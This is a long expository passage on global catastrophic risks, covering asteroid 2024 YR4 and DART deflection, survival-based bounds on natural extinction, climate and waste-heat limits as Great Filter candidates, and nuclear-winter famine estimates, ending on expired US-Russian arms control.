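ATLAS discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city, and it had some chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated probability of impact passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent a formal warning to the UN's space office. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) describes the warning procedure as more than a decade old and never used before. The estimate peaked at 3.1%, the highest on record for a potential asteroid collision, and then fell to zero.

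As astronomers gather observations, we should usually expect the estimated chance of an impact to rise and then fall. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the potential impact lie along a line, all equally likely, and the Earth sits somewhere on that line. The chance of a collision is the Earth's diameter, about 12,700 kilometres, divided by the length of the line. If the line is 1.27 million kilometres long, the chance is 1%. If further observations shorten it to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the line is short enough to miss the Earth, the chance drops to zero. The 3.1% estimate was reasonable when astronomers made it, and about 31 in 32 asteroids with that estimate should miss.

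2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon, and astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again. But a team at Johns Hopkins worked out that the James Webb Space Telescope could see it in February 2026, when it would pass in front of faint stars whose positions the Gaia mission had measured very precisely (*Good news for the moon*). Observations on 18 and 26 February ruled out a lunar impact too (Live Science, *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals*). The asteroid will pass about 21,200 kilometres above the Moon's surface.

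### Moving an asteroid

If an asteroid were on course to hit the Earth, someone would have to push it away. NASA tested the simplest way to do this on 26 September 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. DART weighed about half a tonne and was travelling at 6.1 kilometres a second, according to ESA's *Glimpses of Hera's target asteroids inspire new science* (2024).

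Astronomers chose a pair of asteroids because they could measure the result from Earth. The pair dims each time one asteroid passes in front of the other or through its shadow. Astronomers timed these dips and found that Dimorphos's orbit had shortened from about 11.92 hours to 11.37. *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) gives a refined figure of 33.240 ± 0.024 minutes for the shortening.

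The collision slowed Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres a second. If Dimorphos is 2.4 times as dense as water, DART's own momentum accounted for only about 0.7 millimetres a second of that. The rest came from the recoil as rock flew back off the surface. This recoil is hard to predict because it depends on what the asteroid is made of and how loosely it holds together.

It is still unclear why the orbit shortened by roughly another 30 seconds in the weeks after the impact. *Gravitational scattering of ejecta in the Didymos system* (2025) rules out one proposed cause, that the two asteroids' gravity flung debris out of the system. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) calculates that up to four of the 33 minutes could have come from Dimorphos changing shape, which would mean the push itself was weaker than it seemed.

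The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft has now arrived at Dimorphos. Its first close images, released on 25 November 2026, show a crater across the asteroid's entire width. "The face struck by DART has been flattened", Hera's principal investigator Patrick Michel told IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026), although the other regions look much as they did before. Dimorphos is also tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres wide are orbiting with it and its companion, Didymos. Hera will measure the mass of Dimorphos, which researchers need to calculate how much momentum the collision transferred, and is due to release two small satellites in January 2027 to study its interior more closely.

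A push of 2.7 millimetres a second, like DART's, moves an asteroid about 850 kilometres in a straight line over ten years. A push along the direction of travel moves it roughly three times as far, about 2,600 kilometres, because it also changes the time the asteroid takes to go round the Sun, and the difference builds up with every orbit. To miss the Earth, an asteroid heading for its centre must move about 6,400 kilometres, so a single DART would need some 25 years' notice. A heavier spacecraft, or several, would need less, but astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 less than eight years before its possible impact.

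A ten-kilometre asteroid has about 290,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so the same push from DART would change its speed by around nine billionths of a metre a second, too little to deflect it on any timescale we could plan for. DART therefore demonstrated a defence against asteroids that could destroy a city or region. We would need something far more powerful to deflect one that could cause a mass extinction, probably nuclear explosives, which nobody has tried on an asteroid. Our protection from the largest impacts comes mainly from having searched for such asteroids and found none on course to hit Earth.

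### The deflection dilemma

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro objected that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Dangerous impacts are so rare that, over a century, misuse of the technology might be more likely than a need for it.

The survey figures strengthen this objection. With 95% of kilometre-sized asteroids accounted for, the chance that one of the rest will hit Earth is about 1 in 100,000 per century. A permanent deflection system could at most remove that risk, so we would be safer without it if it raised the probability of a deliberate impact of the same size by more than that amount. It is hard to be confident that any powerful weapon would add so little risk.

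But aiming an asteroid at the Earth is much harder than deflecting one, because an attacker has to hit a target, while a defender can safely push harder than necessary. DART's effect was at the upper end of what scientists had predicted. That was good news for planetary defence, but an error of that kind could make an attacker miss the planet. The attacker also needs an asteroid that is already going to come very close. Apophis, which is a few hundred metres wide, will make an exceptionally close pass on 13 April 2029, but it will still be about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth, a gap too large for a DART-sized push to close in a century.

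An asteroid would make a poor weapon for most purposes. It would take years to arrive, other countries could see it coming and try to deflect it, and a government that wants to destroy a city can already do so in half an hour with a missile. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants to kill everyone, who might prefer a large asteroid because it does more damage than a missile. But nobody can currently move one that large.

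The sensible policy is to keep searching, test deflection on small, harmless asteroids, and put powerful deflectors in space only once someone finds an asteroid that needs deflecting. This would leave us less prepared for a comet that appeared at short notice. The objection that deflectors could be misused will become more serious if spaceflight gets cheap enough for many governments or companies to move large asteroids.

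### What 200,000 years of survival tells us

Asteroids are only one natural danger, and any list of natural dangers may be incomplete. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid needing one by using how long humans have already survived. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt).

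If the extinction rate were 1 in 87,000 per year, μt over 200,000 years would be 200,000 ÷ 87,000, or 2.3, and a species would have an e^(−2.3), or 10%, chance of lasting as long as we have. At higher rates, our survival quickly becomes very unlikely.

| Record of survival | Yearly chance of extinction | Chance of surviving that long | Risk per century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | less than 1 in a million | 0.7% |
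| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 10% | 0.01% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural rate is almost certainly below the first of these figures and probably below the second. The 10% is the chance of our survival record given the rate. Calculating the probability that the true rate is higher would also require an assumption about how likely different rates were before considering that record. The bound covers all natural dangers combined, including those that nobody has thought of.

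The third row deserves less weight because it follows only the lineage that happened to last. The genus survived for two million years, but several species within it did not. Fossils suggest that a typical hominin species existed for between 620,000 and 970,000 years, which implies a yearly extinction rate of a little over one in a million. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 in a million. Both rates are well below the first two bounds but may slightly exceed the third.

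This reasoning applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Our ancestors' survival is no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, which they didn't have. Technology can also make a natural event more dangerous. A small asteroid exploding over a city could look like a nuclear attack and provoke retaliation, and a disease that once would have killed a single isolated group can now spread by plane. The bound is still useful in such cases, because anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year must also believe that modern conditions have made that risk at least 14 times as high as it was for our ancestors.

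### Can survivors trust their own record?

One objection to this calculation is that our long record of survival may provide no evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody could look back on a history in which humans had died out.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives an example with 1,000 planets like ours. Each had a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in the past million years, and the inhabitants had a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Inhabitants survive on the 500 planets without an eruption and on 50 of the 500 with one. Of the 550 planets that now have scientists, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their geological record. The true chance was 50%, so a scientist relying on these records would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If eruptions always killed everyone, no scientist would find one in their planet's record.

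Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this could undermine their bound. They assumed that after a species appears, it must pass some further step, such as developing writing or science, before it can study its past. In their simplest model, that step has the same chance of happening each year. However small they made that chance, the bound loosened only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

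The bias is so small because in a very dangerous world, the few species that develop science must do so quickly. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science after a million. Nearly every species would die out first, and the exceptions would develop science in about 1,000 years. Our history is much longer than that, which is good evidence that our world isn't so dangerous.

The argument fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop. If every species needed 200,000 years, all scientists would find that their species had survived at least that long, however dangerous their world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed time is implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, a species would survive that long only a few times in a billion, and if we accept luck that rare, we should also accept that science might occasionally develop early. They note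 that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as long as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This seems a fair reply, although developing art is very different from developing science.

Other species provide a separate check, because our existence didn't depend on their survival. Most great apes show no sign of a population collapse after the eruption 74,000 years ago, the largest of the past two million years. If humans had survived only by extraordinary luck, we would expect more damage among our relatives.

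Thomas denies that such records are biased, and whether that is right depends largely on whether our existence counts as evidence. We might live in a safe world or in one where half of all planets suffer a disaster that kills everyone. Survivors in both find a clean record, so if we take our existence for granted, we can't use the record to tell which world we are in. But the safe world has twice as many inhabited planets. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with more observers in our position, that doubles the odds that we are in the safe world, just as watching one planet from outside and seeing no disaster would. The same assumption, which Grace's argument uses to reach a bleak view of the future, therefore makes the past look safer.

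Earth's crater record may be biased, but for asteroids we can mostly avoid that dispute by counting those now in orbit, which are there whether or not earlier ones hit us. Ćirković and colleagues accept that telescope searches now matter more than craters for estimating the risk, though they allow a faint possibility that the searches have missed a population of large, dark objects. The Moon's craters are of limited help because most of the large ones date from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago.

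### Could impacts explain the empty sky?

Jiang and colleagues include impacts among their candidates for the Great Filter and point out that the chance of a mass extinction approaches 100% over a long enough time. But a future filter has to strike before a civilisation expands, and impacts are much too rare for that.

Suppose a civilisation takes 10,000 years to get from our stage to the stars, and that every impact large enough to disrupt photosynthesis kills everybody. Both assumptions favour the hypothesis that impacts are the Great Filter. At one such impact every 15 million years, about one civilisation in 1,500 would be hit before reaching the stars. Impacts would take 69 million years to stop 99 civilisations in 100, and over 700 million to account for the whole filter, a factor of 10²¹. Few civilisations would stay at our stage that long without learning to deflect an asteroid.

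Other planetary systems may have many more asteroids than ours. But even if impacts were a thousand times as frequent, about half of all civilisations would survive the 10,000 years. It is also hard to see how large animals could have evolved on a planet hit that often, so impacts that frequent would be part of the past filter.

An impact is also unlikely to prevent recovery. *Extinction of the human species* notes that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the wide range of environments we live in and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. A few thousand people with stored food might outlast the darkness and start again. Of the four requirements, impacts easily meet only the last, because an asteroid that killed everyone on a planet would leave nothing behind to expand, unless the inhabitants had already built machines that could operate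 without them.

Deliberate asteroid impacts could be more common than natural ones, which makes them a slightly better candidate for the Great Filter. But nearly every civilisation would have to destroy itself with one after learning to move large asteroids and before settling beyond its home planet. Advances in spaceflight would make both moving asteroids and settling elsewhere easier.

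## Climate change and the heat of growing energy use

The present warming is a by-product of technology, unlike asteroid impacts, which would happen whether or not anybody lived on Earth. Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat that would otherwise escape into space. Every civilisation needs energy, and burning fuel is the easiest way to get it, so other civilisations may well run into the same problem. Jiang and colleagues count climate change among the candidates for the Great Filter.

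### Harm, collapse and extinction

"Climate catastrophe" can mean that warming does great harm, causes civilisation to collapse worldwide, or kills everyone. There is far more evidence for great harm than for extinction.

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that at 2 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels, the four main maize-producing regions have a 7% chance each year of losing more than a tenth of their production. At 4 °C, the chance is 86%. It also reports that about 30 million people now live where the average annual temperature is above 29 °C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. With medium-high emissions and population growth, about two billion people would live in such heat by 2070.

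In 2022, Kemp and colleagues estimated that the world was on course for 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects about 2.8 °C under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5 °C if governments fully carry out their pledges. These are central estimates, and the planet could warm more than they suggest. The best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the Earth by 3 °C, but Kemp and colleagues cite an 18% chance that the true figure is above 4.5 °C. Some feedbacks are barely understood. In one set of simulations, a type of low cloud that cools the planet broke up at carbon dioxide concentrations we could approach by the end of the century, which added about 8 °C of warming.

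The argument that warming could cause global collapse is more indirect. Kemp and colleagues define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population and severe disruption to systems such as food supply. Warming might cause one through a chain of failures. For instance, several harvests could fail in the same year, leading exporting countries to ban food sales abroad. Prices could then soar elsewhere, and weak governments could fall or go to war. Changes in climate have contributed to the collapse of earlier societies, although those societies couldn't import grain from another continent. Trade protects us against local failures but also helps a large one spread. Kemp and colleagues want researchers to study such chains at 3 °C of warming and above, and say most work stops at lower temperatures.

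Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, reply that extreme scenarios already get too much attention. The estimate of two billion people in extreme heat comes from a scenario they consider implausible, in which the world has no climate policy and still relies heavily on coal in 2100. They prefer a scenario with 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming. For that range, economists estimate damage of about 2% to 15% of world income in 2100, while income per person more than doubles in most countries even on a pessimistic view of growth. Someone whose income doubles and then falls by 15% is still 70% better off. Burgess and colleagues also warn that people have used fear of catastrophe to excuse terrible policies, including forced sterilisation during the overpopulation scare of the 1960s and 1970s.

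The charge of overemphasis rests on counts of how often reports from the UN's climate panel mention the most extreme scenarios. Kemp and colleagues replied that these counts are a poor measure of whether anyone has assessed catastrophic risk. That seems right, since a paper can use an extreme scenario to study crop yields without asking whether governments would survive the result. The 15% loss of income is not a worst case either, because a formula that converts warming into lost income leaves out war. But *Climate Endgame* describes routes to collapse without estimating the probability of any of them, and the warming that would make them most likely now looks less likely than it did.

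There is even less evidence that warming could cause human extinction. Kemp and colleagues note that the closest attempts to work out how it could kill everyone are popular science books. They define an extinction threat broadly, as anything that plausibly contributes significantly to the total risk of extinction. Warming might qualify by making nuclear war more likely, or by making it harder for survivors to recover from one.

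Direct extinction from heat would take far more warming than anyone projects for this century. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) collects the thresholds. A rapid rise of about 6 °C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. A rise of 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals, though the coolest regions would remain habitable. At roughly 42 °C above the present average, large amounts of water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere and the planet would gradually lose its oceans to space. This process, which astronomers call the moist greenhouse, would end life as we know it on the surface.

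### A civilisation and its planet

Moving from our own prospects to civilisations in general means replacing climate forecasts with a much simpler model. Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2018), in *The Anthropocene Generalized*, built one from two linked equations, one for a civilisation's population and one for the state of its planet. The population uses the planet's resources to grow. Using them degrades the environment, which reduces the number of people the planet can support. In an interview in Scientific American's *Alien Anthropocene*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank described three outcomes:

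- **Steady state:** growth slows and the population settles at a level the planet can support.
- **Die-off:** the population overshoots that level and then shrinks, in some runs by 90%, before it settles.
- **Collapse:** the population and the number the planet can support both plunge.

Frank and colleagues also modelled civilisations that switched to a cleaner source of energy. Some that switched late seemed to recover but then collapsed, because the planet had already moved too far from its original state.

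Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, replaced the abstract environment with carbon dioxide and temperature. Their model has these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Setting for Earth |
|---|---|---|
| N | population | 1.29 billion in 1820 |
| N_max | the most people the planet could feed | – |
| P | carbon dioxide in the air | P₀ = 284 parts per million in 1820 |
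| T | average temperature | T₀ in 1820 |
| R₀ | population growth rate before industry | fitted to history |
| ΔP | extra carbon dioxide that goes with a doubled growth rate | 30 parts per million |
| ΔT | warming the civilisation can tolerate | 5 °C |
| C | yearly emissions per person | fitted to history |

The population changes at the rate

dN/dt = min[N × R₊, R₀ × (N_max − N)] − N × R₋

where

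R₊ = R₀ × (1 + (P − P₀)/ΔP) and R₋ = R₀ × ((T − T₀)/ΔT)²

R₊ is the growth that technology makes possible, with carbon dioxide used as a proxy for the amount of technology. The "min" means that the population grows at this rate until it nears N_max, when the remaining room limits its growth. R₋ is the loss from warming. Because this loss depends on the square of the warming, the first degree does little damage and later ones do much more.

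Two more equations link population to temperature. Emissions are proportional to population N, so carbon dioxide P rises at the rate dP/dt = C × N. Temperature rises with the logarithm of carbon dioxide, roughly as T = T₀ + 4 × ln(P/P₀) for the Earth, which gives 2.8 °C of warming for a doubling.

We can see what these equations imply by asking where gains and losses balance once the population is pressing against its ceiling. Setting R₀ × (N_max − N) equal to N × R₋ gives

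N = N_max / (1 + ((T − T₀)/ΔT)²)

With a tolerance of 5 °C, the planet supports 80% of the maximum after 2.5 °C of warming, half after 5 °C, and a tenth after 15 °C. These figures depend on the chosen tolerance, so they are not evidence of what 5 °C of warming would do to us. Savitch and colleagues chose 5 °C because it is typical of the range climate scientists consider. A civilisation with a tolerance of 10 °C would lose only a fifth of its maximum after 5 °C of warming.

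The outcome depends mostly on how fast the population grows compared with how fast the climate changes. Savitch and colleagues measure this with a ratio, γ, which is the time the population takes to grow divided by the time a full-sized population would take to warm the planet by ΔT. If γ is small, the population reaches its ceiling before the climate changes much, but if γ is large, warming stops its growth first. Their fit to Earth's history gives a γ of 1.94, so we are on the dangerous side, though not by much.

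Warming depends on the ratio P/P₀, so the amount of carbon dioxide a planet starts with matters. Adding 284 parts per million to an atmosphere that began with 284 warms the planet by 2.8 °C, but adding the same amount to one that began with ten times as much would warm it by only about 0.4 °C. Civilisations that start with little carbon dioxide, as ours did, can therefore change their climate most easily.

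Savitch and colleagues' model leaves out any response by the civilisation and any removal of carbon dioxide, since natural removal takes around a million years. Temperature in the model therefore keeps rising for as long as anyone is alive to burn fuel. The model can show how often warming interrupts growth, but not how often it destroys civilisations, because the civilisations in it can't change course.

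The 2018 model does include a change of energy source. *How do we know there is such a thing as a long-term...*, a summary of this research on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Frank considers steady states, die-offs and collapses roughly equally likely in that model. Those shares depend on which settings the modellers tried, so they aren't probabilities for real civilisations. Even if they were, and every die-off were fatal, one civilisation in three would survive, so climate would account for a factor of 3 in a filter of about 10²¹.

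### The heat that clean energy leaves behind

A civilisation could stop burning fuel and still overheat, because nearly all the energy it uses ends up as heat, whether it drives a car or lights a room. Our waste heat is small for now, at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases we have added. But it grows with energy use, and *Searching for Technosignatures* (2019) suggests that such heating could be universal on planets with growing technological civilisations.

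Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. A planet in balance radiates away as much heat as it receives, and it radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Balbi and Lingam's formula for the new temperature is therefore

T = T₀ × (1 + H/S)^(1/4)

where H is waste heat, S is absorbed sunlight, and T₀ is the original temperature in kelvins, which is 288 (15 °C) for the Earth.

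For a rise of 6 °C, 1 + H/S must equal (294/288)⁴, or 1.086. Waste heat must then be 8.6% of absorbed sunlight, about 10,300 terawatts, which is 516 times what we use now. At 1% growth a year, reaching that level would take ln(516)/ln(1.01), or about 630 years. The same method gives the rest of the table.

| Years from now | Energy use, growing 1% a year | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|
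| 100 | 54 terawatts | 0.03 °C |
| 300 | 400 terawatts | 0.2 °C |
| 500 | 2,900 terawatts | 1.7 °C |
| 630 | 10,300 terawatts | 6 °C |
| 840 | 87,000 terawatts | 42 °C (moist greenhouse) |
| 870 | 120,000 terawatts, equal to absorbed sunlight | 54 °C |

Halving the heat produced by everything we do, through greater efficiency, would delay every stage of the warming by only 70 years, the time that heat takes to double at 1% annual growth. Cutting it to a tenth would delay the warming by 230 years. The growth rate matters much more. At 2% a year, the 6 °C rise arrives in about 315 years, and at 0.1% it takes more than 6,000. Balbi and Lingam find that with growth of at least 1% a year, a planet becomes uninhabitable within 1,000 years of the start of its industrial growth, whichever common type of star it orbits.

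Solar power helps because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Panels add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover. The Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight, so perfectly black and efficient panels would add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power. That would delay the schedule by about 120 years. Real panels add more heat per unit of power because they turn only part of the light they absorb into electricity. The total sunlight reaching the planet, about 170,000 terawatts, also limits growth. Wind, water and tidal power add no heat directly, but it is doubtful that they could supply such enormous growth.

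The argument no longer applies if energy use stops growing or moves off the planet. Slower growth only delays reaching the limit, so growth on the planet must eventually end. A civilisation could instead put its factories and computers in space, where their heat does no harm, but beaming the power back would still heat the planet. Balbi and Lingam also mention shading the planet to offset the extra heat. Offsetting 10,300 terawatts would mean blocking 8.6% of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs, which would harm anything that depends on that light.

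A civilisation would probably not grow past this limit without noticing. In the table, more than three centuries pass between a warming of 1.7 °C and the moist greenhouse, and people would know what was causing the warming. Stopping the energy use would also cool the planet quickly. Carbon dioxide stays in the air after people stop burning fuel, but waste heat ends when the machines are switched off, and the planet then radiates the excess away.

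A limit on energy use would not prevent interstellar travel either. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to 1% of the speed of light takes at least 4.5 × 10¹⁸ joules, or about two and a half days of humanity's present energy use. Real engines would waste much of their energy, but a civilisation that held steady at 1,000 terawatts, with only about 0.6 °C of warming from waste heat, could still launch many such ships.

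### What technology adds and removes

Technology caused the warming, but cheap low-carbon power is the main reason to expect less warming. Falling renewable energy prices, along with climate policy, have made the highest emissions scenarios less plausible. Burgess and colleagues point out that the International Energy Agency has repeatedly lowered its projection of emissions under governments' stated policies. The evidence on switching energy sources late is also more encouraging for the Earth than Frank's results. Most climate models show temperature roughly levelling off once net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, provided that warming hasn't already set off large natural releases.

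Solar geoengineering could act much faster. Aircraft would spread fine particles in the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Suppose greenhouse gases alone would have warmed the world by 3 °C, but the particles hold warming to 1.5 °C. If the flights stopped, most of the other 1.5 °C would arrive within a decade or two, several times faster than the warming of recent decades. Researchers call this rapid warming termination shock.

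Kemp and colleagues conclude that spraying particles could improve the most likely outcome while making the worst ones worse. A brief interruption would do little harm, because any country with suitable aircraft could resume the flights. The danger is a war or pandemic severe enough to keep every country from resuming them, because the survivors would then face rapid warming as well. Geoengineering may therefore reduce the harm from climate change and still raise the risk of a collapse without recovery. This is a strong reason to cut emissions even if the particles work, because the rapid warming can be no larger than the warming the particles had been offsetting.

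Artificial intelligence adds to electricity demand. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, some 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projects about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. The 2030 figure equals a constant 0.11 terawatts, around half a per cent of the 20 terawatts humanity now uses. As waste heat, it would be about a millionth of absorbed sunlight. The effect on the climate depends on whether the electricity comes from gas and coal. Data centres may also strain local grids long before their demand is large on a world scale.

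AI also has benefits, some of them already measurable. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their weather model GraphCast had beaten the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Good forecasts help people prepare for storms and help grid operators plan around wind and sunshine. DeepMind also said in 2016 that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling in a Google data centre by up to 40%, although cooling is only part of a data centre's consumption and the figure is the company's own. The International Energy Agency estimates that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions by about 5% of the energy sector's total in 2035. That cut would far exceed the emissions from running data centres, but it depends on people adopting the applications and not spending the savings on more energy.

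### Could overheating explain the empty sky?

Overheating fairly well meets one of the four requirements for a future filter, which is that it must strike before a civilisation expands. Fossil fuels can change a climate within a few centuries of industrialisation, while Balbi and Lingam cite about 100,000 years to reach a neighbouring star with chemical rockets. The waste-heat limit comes later, after 600 to 900 years in the worked example, which leaves a civilisation more time to build faster spacecraft.

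Planetary heating is much less convincing as a threat to nearly every civilisation. Some planets will have little coal or oil, or so much carbon dioxide to begin with that burning fuel hardly warms them. Waste heat is harder to escape because it follows from thermodynamics, but it kills only civilisations that keep increasing their energy use on the planet after the danger is clear. Balbi and Lingam suggest that short lifespans might partly explain why we haven't met other civilisations, because few would exist at any one time. That could account for a lack of radio signals, but the Great Filter also has to explain why no earlier civilisation expanded into space before it died.

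Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose that civilisations either collapse as their growth becomes unsustainable or see the danger and deliberately give up growth. They argue that either outcome would fit the absence of civilisations that use the energy of whole galaxies. They present this as a hypothesis that has no evidence yet, and it relies on extending a law of city growth to entire planets. For the second outcome to explain the absence, every group that gave up growth at home would also have to give up expansion into space permanently, even though a few starships need little energy.

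Another weakness of the argument is that a civilisation might recover. A collapse that cuts the population by 90% also cuts emissions and waste heat, and on Earth it would leave hundreds of millions of people. They might find it hard to rebuild, but they would have a very long time to try. Machines that could work in space wouldn't need a cool planet, so they could outlast a collapse. A civilisation near the waste-heat limit would have strong reasons to build them, because moving its industry off the planet would be the only way to keep growing.

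## Nuclear war and engineered pathogens

Unlike fossil fuels, nuclear weapons and pathogens engineered as weapons are made to destroy. Nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to make, and nine states have them. The skills needed to engineer a dangerous pathogen are spreading much more widely, and small groups may eventually have them.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across a wide area. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air carries soot high into the atmosphere. The effect on the climate depends mainly on how high the soot gets. Rain washes most of it out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but the stratosphere lies above the weather, so soot that gets there can stay for years. This soot absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which lifts the soot higher, while winds spread it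 around the world. Less light reaches the ground, temperature and rainfall drop, and many crops fail to ripen before the frost. Researchers call the most severe version of this a nuclear winter.

Scientists have observed part of this process after large forest fires. In Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–2020, sunlight heated the smoke, which rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. But those fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot each, and the smallest war in the table below would send up 250 times as much.

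The main famine estimates come from linked models of climate, crops and fisheries. They are based on the world of 2010, with 6.7 billion people, and assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the crops now fed to livestock. The first five rows cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers a war between Russia and the United States and its allies.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 |
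|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every row, hunger threatens at least nine times as many people as the bombs kill, and most of those threatened by hunger live in countries that took no part in the war. Calories from the main crops drop by 7% after the smallest war and by about 90% after the largest.

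The number of deaths also depends on how people use the remaining food. If they shared it evenly around the world, wasted none, and ate all the crops now fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. That is very unlikely after a nuclear war, but it means that political decisions could determine whether a couple of billion people survive. With 150 million tonnes, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their population, though Australia and New Zealand would do much better.

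### How much soot would rise?

Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth. They disagree about how much would get there.

Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, describe the best-known sceptical result, a 2018 simulation by Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They modelled an explosion over a suburb of Atlanta and found that most of the smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere. Reisner's team assumed dry air, a moderate wind and about 9 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Experience from the Second World War suggests that firestorms need more than 40 kilograms per square metre.

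Redfern and colleagues tested how much the weather matters by simulating sixteen fires. Moisture made the biggest difference. When damp air rises and its water condenses, it releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher. Stronger winds kept the smoke lower. The dry air and wind in the Los Alamos simulation would therefore both have held the smoke down. But Redfern and colleagues modelled burning forest debris, at 13 kilograms per square metre, so their simulations can't tell us how high the smoke from a burning city would go either. (Two of them, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen, have also worked on studies that predict severe cooling.)

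Both sides may be right about the fires they modelled, since a leafy suburb has much less to burn than a dense city centre. The total would then depend on which places the weapons hit.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross suspects the laboratories of protecting a strategy that relies on being able to strike first. If nuclear winter is real, a country that destroyed its enemy would starve even without retaliation, which *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) calls self-assured destruction. The laboratories' interest is a good reason to check their assumptions, but it isn't evidence about how much flammable material a city contains.

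The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review Congress requested, left the dispute unresolved. The committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found that researchers know little about how much material in cities would burn, how high the smoke would rise, or how quickly rain would remove it, and that these uncertainties add up along the chain from explosion to famine. It recommended that several teams run their models on the same scenarios to show where their results diverge.

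The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, and the committee considers countries more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them. The estimate of over five billion deaths assumes 4,400 warheads on cities, so it is close to a worst case. But using half as many weapons wouldn't necessarily halve the soot. In the table, 500 weapons produce only about a quarter more soot than 250 of the same size, presumably because the first weapons hit the places with the most to burn. A UN panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

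### Fewer weapons, no treaty

The number of nuclear weapons in the world has fallen from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s to a recent total of about 12,500, according to *Extinction of the human species*. But New START, the last treaty that limited the US and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

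Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that each country has roughly 4,000 warheads, of which about 1,700 are deployed. Both could therefore deploy many more without building any. The deployed figure is above the treaty's limit partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. US officials argued that a treaty without China was no longer worth extending. China is on course for about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

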